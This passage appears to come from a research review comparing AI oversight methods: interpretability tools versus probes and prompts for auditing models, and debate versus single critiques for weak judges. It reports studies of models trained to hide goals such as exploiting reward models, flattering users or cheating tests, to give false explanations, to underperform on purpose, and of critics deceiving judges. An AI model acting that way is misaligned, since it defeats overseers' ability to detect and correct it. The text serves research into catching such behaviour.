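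A guarantee is also more useful when an attacker causes the failures, because a measured failure rate then covers only the attacks tested. One of the heuristic privacy defences scrambled confidence scores and looked strong against the standard attack. When Aerni and colleagues used an attack that ignored those scores, the measured leak almost tripled.

Verified code can be as useful as unverified code. Its main drawback is the extra labour for developers, and AI is making that labour cheaper. CaMeL and differential privacy make the product less useful for as long as people use it. Better planners are reducing this loss for CaMeL, but no comparable improvement is visible yet for private training of large models.

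For both, the best balance in the experiments came from a looser version of the strict method, such as DRIFT's adjustable plans or DP-SGD with very little noise. If the full guarantee is impractical, weakening it is worth trying before going back to a filter.

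## Does analysing circuits beat probes and prompts?

Circuit analysis is meant to explain how a model works, while guarantees on code and data flow don't require that understanding. When developers can label examples of what they are looking for, probes and prompts usually work as well or better and take far less effort. Circuit analysis should have a better chance in auditing, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong, but so far simpler tools have mostly done better there too.

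### From activations to a circuit

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Researchers run the model on billions of tokens and record the activations at one layer. For each activation x, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, the autoencoder calculates a much longer list of features z and then uses z to rebuild x:

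z = σ(xW + b)

x̂ = zV + c

The function σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the thresholds, the matrices W and V, and the lists b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero features in z).

Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many features. It has 500,000 features and uses about 60 of them to describe each activation. To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model the passages that most activate that feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the features are not guaranteed to cover every concept.

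Features at one layer don't show how one feature affects another. For that, researchers often use *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what one of the model's MLP layers does to its input. They then trace the circuit behind a single answer:

1. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and add back whatever the transcoders get wrong as a fixed error, so that the answer stays the same.
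2. Freeze the model's attention and normalisation at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is now a weighted sum of earlier features and errors.
3. Multiply each earlier feature's activity by its weight to get its contribution.
4. Work back from the answer, keeping only the largest contributions.
5. Suppress a feature in the original model, and check that the answer changes as the circuit predicts.

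Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. If the total input is 2, "Texas" accounts for three quarters of it, so suppressing "Texas" should make the model less likely to answer "Austin". This analysis explains only one answer to one prompt, and it omits any part of the model's computation that the transcoders failed to reproduce.

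Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute upfront. For *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an autoencoder with 512,000 features for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. If each activation has 4,000 numbers, an autoencoder of that size has about 4.1 billion weights, compared with 4,001 for a linear probe. A probe needs labelled examples, but these can cost very little. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 labelled examples per concept at under $0.00006 each, or less than a cent per concept.

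Suppose an autoencoder costs $200,000 and finds concepts without any labels. To pay for itself, it would have to replace 20 million probes if labels cost a cent per concept, but only 20 if experts labelled the data at $10,000 per concept. The crossover point therefore depends mainly on how much the labels cost, provided the autoencoder works as well as the probes.

### Steering with known concepts

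AxBench tests steering on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method must make the model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its reply to an ordinary instruction. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that repeats "baseball" endlessly gets zero overall because it scores zero for fluency. To steer with a sparse autoencoder, researchers hold the concept's feature at a high value while the model writes. The table gives average scores over two layers of each model.

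| Method | How it steers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Turns up the feature with the matching label | 0.16 | 0.17 |

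Prompting scored 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the sparse autoencoder barely improved. An asymptotic advantage for the autoencoder would produce the opposite pattern, though a comparison of only two model sizes is weak evidence.

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a passage. Difference in means reached an AUROC of 94.2, while the sparse autoencoder reached 69.5. Choosing the autoencoder's feature with labelled examples, instead of by its published label, raised its score to 91.7. Much of the autoencoder's low detection score therefore came from bad labels.

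Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench using better labels. They took posts that users had tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks. They say AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, so they tried 20 for each and tested the chosen strength on instructions that had not been used to choose it. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

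That comparison favours the autoencoder. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and the simpler Stack Exchange labels raised prompting's score as well as the autoencoder's, so they would probably have raised LoRA's too. Keeping only the best matches also meant testing concepts that the autoencoder was already known to represent. Prompting still beat the autoencoder despite these advantages. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions, but that training is why a developer would use prompting.

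The gap with prompting mostly closed on the score for including the concept, so the features do influence what the model writes about. The remaining gap in the overall score must come mostly from fluency and following instructions, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage". Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses the autoencoder's main advantage. A developer with labels could learn a steering direction from them without training an autoencoder.

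### Probing with poor data

A sparse autoencoder might still help a probe when labelled data is scarce or unreliable, because a few meaningful features leave less room for error than thousands of raw numbers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

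The researchers asked what autoencoder probes would add for someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, that person would choose the method with the best score on validation data and then use it on new data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the final test, when some will score best by luck.

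With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not improve the average when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Under these harder conditions, autoencoder probes had the best validation score on as many as 40 tasks.

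Validation data is a poor guide when its labels are wrong or when new data differs from it, so the team compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression under both conditions. In one test they flipped up to half of the training labels, and in another they ran the probes on changed inputs, such as text in another language. Logistic regression did better on average in both. The autoencoders revealed mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but ordinary probes could also find similar problems.

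Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results when they used GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. One of their methods, *prompted probing*, adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. It needed the fewest labelled examples. Reading the model's yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline without any training examples, but probes outperformed it once they had enough data.

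Prompted probing requires running the model again on the text, while a probe on autoencoder features uses activations from the original run. Tillman and Mossing used the 1,000 most informative features. If each activation has 4,000 numbers, computing those features takes about 4 million multiplications per token, a thousand times more than an ordinary probe needs but far fewer than another run of a large model. They recommend autoencoder probes when a developer has enough compute to train the autoencoder but not to run the model again for every check.

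The autoencoder probe's advantage over ordinary probes may come from using every token rather than from the autoencoder itself. It took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, while the ordinary probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage, which disappeared when they let the ordinary probe use every token too. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the highest raw activations, which didn't help, but they did not test a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In two of four tests, their autoencoder probes also did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, after allowing for how well each did on familiar ones.

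Tillman and Mossing mention another baseline outside their main experiment, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on more data, which matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They see more use for activation methods in catching misalignment, because a model asked to judge its own output might report it as safe when it isn't. A probe that adds no prompt can't trigger this behaviour. This is a good reason to read activations, but it applies equally to ordinary probes.

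### Audits of planted behaviours

Auditors usually have no labelled examples of the problem. In the 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the models that scored its answers. The team that failed could only query the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. Because those three teams had both, the exercise could not show how much each one helped.

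In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end, it had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

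With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were *black-box*, meaning they used only the target model's inputs and outputs. They used another language model to write varied prompts that took the target outside ordinary conversation, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

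Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, but two black-box tools helped more. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder's features, and 15 with each of the black-box tools. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out what they meant. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which is well behind current models, so a stronger one might have worked it out.

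These comparisons leave open whether an auditor can learn anything from an internal tool that better questioning would not reveal. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding what each model would reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree that used one to four of ten input fields. In one scenario, a model might say yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. They trained a third of the models to explain their real rule, a third to give a false explanation, and a third to give none.

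An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second language model applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that were right, each with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
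| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, with a search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise the best tool was *relevance patching*, a refinement of ordinary gradients. Gradients estimate how much the answer would change if part of the input changed slightly. Both methods work backwards through the model once and need no autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

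Zhong and colleagues found that gradient-method scores separated fields that affected the decision from those that did not, with an AUROC above 79. The autoencoder's scores were no better than guessing. Other tools mostly detected which fields were in the prompt, information the agent could already see. The team also proved that a tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that its output adds about the model's answers. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

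Even the best tool, relevance patching, looks less impressive next to the program in the last row of the table, which had no access to the model's internals. The program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their votes. When explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. However, its search relied on the rule being a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

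### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find in a model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One of them recovered a secret word from a model that had learned to give hints about the word without saying it. The word was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor could look for concepts that the prompt didn't account for. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the same search won't reveal it.

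*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system for studying ordinary mistakes. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for odd behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs a and b, so the original names were causing the mistake.

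The team then tested whether tools that read a model's internals could help predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some set-ups it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model tested. The tools also didn't improve predictions by two other companies' models, or by Opus after Claude Fable 5 had worked for a night on improving the prompts and settings.

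The tools changed Opus's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped. Their output almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but didn't connect the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

Nobody would need these tools here, because running the edited prompt gives the answer directly. A full investigation costs about $1–2. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that could be checked this way, and accept that internal tools are meant for questions that can't be. They still think the failure is a bad sign for those harder questions. Their tools only read activations. Tracing a cause to its effect may require analysing the weights or a circuit, which they did not test.

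People often defend these tools by saying that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the explanation for a model's behaviour, including one where a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In every case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

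### What an internal tool found in a 2026 audit

A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested is the best candidate for something that black-box work missed. Anthropic (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a natural language autoencoder. One part of the autoencoder turns an activation into text, and a second part, trained together with the first, rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the text indicated the model suspected it was being tested even in evaluations where it almost never said so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

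The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the suspicions the tool reported were not simply made up. But SWE-bench tasks look like tests, and another model might have guessed this from the same transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most published case studies of this kind lack a comparison with such a model, so it is hard to tell how much the activations added. Training also rewards a description only for helping the second part rebuild the activation, which a false description might do. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave firmer evidence without an autoencoder, because researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and saw its behaviour change.

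Anthropic also tested the natural language autoencoder in an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Dubach reports that auditing agents using it succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines. That implies a baseline success rate of about 3%, so the tool helped, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time.

### Where circuit analysis could take the lead

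In Pando, looking inside the model helped most when observations were scarce. With three example answers, relevance patching raised accuracy by just over 10 points when explanations were false or missing. With ten, it added about 4 or 5 points, and the gain kept shrinking with more examples. Looking inside therefore offers little advantage to an auditor who can question a chatbot a million times, but it may help one who has a single record of an agent's week-long project and cannot repeat it.

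Internal tools can also help when people don't know what to look for in a large dataset. *Data Centric Interpretability for LLM Based Multi Agent* describes a search through 114 gigabytes of training records from models playing the strategy game Diplomacy. Sparse autoencoders found role-playing, garbled text and switches between languages, while a language model that summarised the records found strategies and bugs in the game. An autoencoder may be worth adding to such a search even if the summaries are more useful overall.

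Black-box methods are weakest when a model deliberately hides what it can do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. This is a reason to want tools that examine a model's internals, but a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that current ones give no clear gains to AI agents that investigate models.

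Circuit tracing has had few fair tests. Pando tested it on a small model with transcoders made for the original Gemma, and these transcoders may have lacked features for the rules that fine-tuning added. A better test would use models of several sizes that had learned a bad behaviour from a flawed reward rather than from descriptions of it, along with models that had no such behaviour. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so there was no penalty for false accusations.

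One group of auditors would trace circuits, while others would use edited prompts, ordinary probes or gradients. Every group would have the same budget, and the circuit-tracing group's budget would have to cover its share of training the transcoders. All the groups would predict what the models did in new situations that they could not test themselves. The testers would then vary the budget, the number of audits sharing each set of transcoders, and model size.

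If circuit tracing beat the baselines only when its upfront work was spread over hundreds of audits, it would suit a large developer or a public testing body better than a single team. If its lead grew with model size on an equal budget, that would be evidence of an asymptotic advantage. If gradients or edited prompts did as well at every size, a developer would have little reason to trace the circuit.

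## Does debate help a judge more than cheaper ways of judging?

Unlike circuit analysis, which looks for problems inside a model, debate tries to make a model's answers easier to judge from outside. The simplest way to use debate is to have models argue before a judge, who gives one verdict, without training them to debate. This helps some judges a lot, but a single critique usually helps them just as much, and a better prompt or a stronger judge can remove most of the gain.

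### From the judge alone to a full debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with a series of methods that use less compute. A stronger model, the *proposer*, writes an answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The last column shows how many model calls each method needs after the proposer has answered.

| Method | What the judge sees | Model calls |
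|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Only the problem, which it tries to solve | 1 |
| Answer only | The problem and the proposer's answer | 1 |
| One critique | The answer and a critic's opening verdict, with reasons | 2 |
| Consultancy | The answer and two speeches defending it | 3 |
| Full debate | The answer, the critique and two speeches from each side | 6 |

One critique takes fewer calls than consultancy, so any fair test of debate should include it.

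### Early gains came from hidden text

The first encouraging results, now mostly of historical interest, came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models instead of people. After a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for naive baselines.

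Debaters in these experiments could help the judge just by quoting the hidden text, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read that text too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

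Consultancy was also an artificially weak baseline. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the consultants in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed them would be right 50% of the time. If the consultants could choose their own answers and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time.

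Models can also be bad at defending answers they think are wrong. A New York University team abandoned an experiment with judges who couldn't program, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. Their proposer defends its own answer, and the critic may agree or disagree with it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 (a benchmark unrelated to the Alignment Research Center), all with answers that a program could check.

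They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy rewards a judge who accepts everything when most answers are correct. For the verdict "correct",

F1 = 2 × (answers rightly called correct) / (answers called correct + answers that are correct).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

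The next table gives the macro-F1 scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's June 2026 follow-up, which added maths problems. The first model in each pair debated and the second judged.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
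| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The May paper covered the five pairings on logic and code. On the first three, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (a point is 0.01), although the gain on the Qwen pairing was 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. On the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points. Neither was significant, but the tests could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

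Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected barely changed. The extra computing did not explain the gain on the programming problems, since adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate answer, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

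Consultancy should not be the only baseline, because on maths all three judges did better when they saw only the answer than when they also read the proposer's defence of it. Debate beats the better of those two methods by 14 to 15 points in the first three rows and by 5 points for the larger Qwen pair on maths. In the other four rows it is level or behind.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. On the three pairings where debate helped in May, 94–99% of the judge's verdicts were the same with one critique as with the full debate. A developer could therefore drop four of the six calls with no measurable loss.

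One commenter on the follow-up objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly, which debate encourages. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, on which debate beat consultancy by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points in the first three pairings. These gains were smaller than on macro-F1 but still significant.

### The critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

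In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no advantage over its judge. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored 0.7 points above its judge. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain.

To test the second condition, the team counted how many correct verdicts came from the judge working through the problem itself. With a critic, judges in the three successful pairings did this for at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did it for 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one.

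The experiment had only five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so it can't show which condition matters. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, which may explain their success instead. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a hypothesis. A developer could still test it cheaply on a few hundred answers before paying for critiques.

The judge may also add little to the critic's verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so the developer could have used the critic's verdict without a judge. In the follow-up, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the team still concludes that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

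A weak judge is useful when the developer trusts it more than the critic. But these critics had no reason to mislead anyone, and the same commenter described the method as a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The experiment shows that a weaker model can benefit from a stronger one's honest opinion, but not that it would notice a lie. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose testing this more directly by measuring how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

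Errors in the answer key can make a good critic look bad. On an earlier benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, which gives ten values for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine.

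### Improving the judge instead

A developer can also spend the money on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems. They kept the debates the same, replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had debated, and simplified the judge's prompt.

| Judge | Prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
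| 35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Debate's lead over consultancy falls from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt and to 3.3 with the stronger judge. With both changes, the lead is 1.9 points, which is not significant. The scores with a critic hardly change, so the lead shrinks because the baselines improve. The judge's original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing example, which seems to have led the smaller model to reject correct programs. About half of debate's original lead on this pairing therefore came from a badly tuned baseline. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

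With the stronger judge, one critique still added 5 to 6 points over the answer alone, even though the same model wrote the critique and served as the judge. Perhaps a second look under different instructions helps by itself. A natural baseline would be to have the judge examine each answer twice, without a critic.

### People as judges

Michael and colleagues chose questions their judges had no strong opinions about, whereas Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who already had a view. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever had a commercial market. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

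The study analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments. In the main debate experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In the consultancy experiment, where a single copy argued for an assigned statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so its members would probably have improved somewhat just by guessing again. With 92 people, the margin of error around the final 57.6% is about 10 points, so that score is consistent with guessing, which would average 50%. A second group, who read a debate before discussing it, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise was not significant by itself, but the two groups together did clearly better than chance.

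Discussing the debate with other people did not help. A vote weighted by confidence did better. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but it requires paying several people for each verdict.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in ordinary debates, where people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates designed to exploit a common bias, and the most confident were right less than half the time. People familiar with the bias were no better at resisting it. A persuasive AI might learn to exploit such biases, so accuracy in ordinary debates may overstate how well people would judge its debates.

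### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. This table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after the debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
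| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, which left debate little room to help. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse under consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so this judge did best when it read no arguments. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, ended up close to guessing.

Every AI judge was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so on these questions, asking a model directly would have been more accurate than having a person judge a debate between two AIs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that any method of oversight should have to beat deferring to the AI. Deferring doesn't protect against a model that lies, but an experiment with honest models should still report how accurate deferring is.

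### How judging changes with the ability gap

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, since Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability and Gemma too weak to follow them. The evidence is tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

A very weak judge may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The advantage therefore switched to debate as judges got stronger, though the paper measured this for only one pair of debaters. The models' agreement is also poor evidence that their answer is correct if both share a mistake or want to deceive the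 judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a general relation between ability and successful oversight. They treat oversight as a game and give each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. As in chess, an overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins 76%.

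They then relate skill at the game to general ability g, which they take from a public leaderboard. Skill stays at a floor E₁ until g reaches a threshold g₁. It then rises in a straight line,

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

until g reaches a second threshold, g₂, after which it stays level. If α is larger for overseers than for opponents, greater ability helps oversight.

In debates on three of four sets of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat, so a judge's success depended on its own ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. In a game where the opponent hid a backdoor in a program, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did.

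Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, that overall chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The chances were lower for larger gaps.

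Differences in the games' rules partly explain debate's lead over the others. A debate judge has to pick one of two sides, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time, close to the 51.7% calculated for debate. The experiments also used models of about GPT-4o's generation and didn't test consultancy or a single critique. They suggest that debate needs capable judges, but they don't show at what point it overtakes a cheaper way of judging.

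In nearly all of these experiments' debates, the debaters could argue as they liked, which is called free-form debate. The theorems described earlier assume much stricter rules, such as splitting a disputed claim until the judge can check one small part. Results from free-form debates therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

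### The price of a verdict

The crossover point for a critique depends on the critic, the judge and the stakes. Suppose a judge who sees only the answer is right with probability j, and the critic is right with probability k. The judge adopts the critic's verdict in a fraction f of cases, without being able to tell when the critic is right. The critique then raises the judge's accuracy by f(k − j). If it costs c, and a wrong verdict does damage worth w, it pays for itself when

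f · (k − j) · w > c.

With j = 0.80, k = 0.90 and f = 0.8, the critique raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. A 5-cent critique is worth buying if a wrong verdict costs more than about 63 cents. An expert who charges $20 and is right 98% of the time is the better choice if a wrong verdict costs more than about $200. A stronger judge that reached 90% accuracy for an extra 3 cents would be better than the critique however much a wrong verdict costs.

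By the same rule, the four further calls that a full debate requires are justified only if they improve accuracy further. In the pairings where debate helped most, Elasky and colleagues could measure no further gain from these calls, so higher stakes would not justify them.

If the critic is trying to mislead the judge, k can fall below j, and a judge who always follows the critic becomes less accurate than one who never saw the critique. A judge who can tell good objections from bad ones could still benefit, because even a dishonest critic may point out real errors. Developers who want to use debate against deception therefore need to test judges with critics told to deceive, and measure how often the judge follows the critic when it is right and when it is wrong.

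## Does training with debate beat training on a judge's score?

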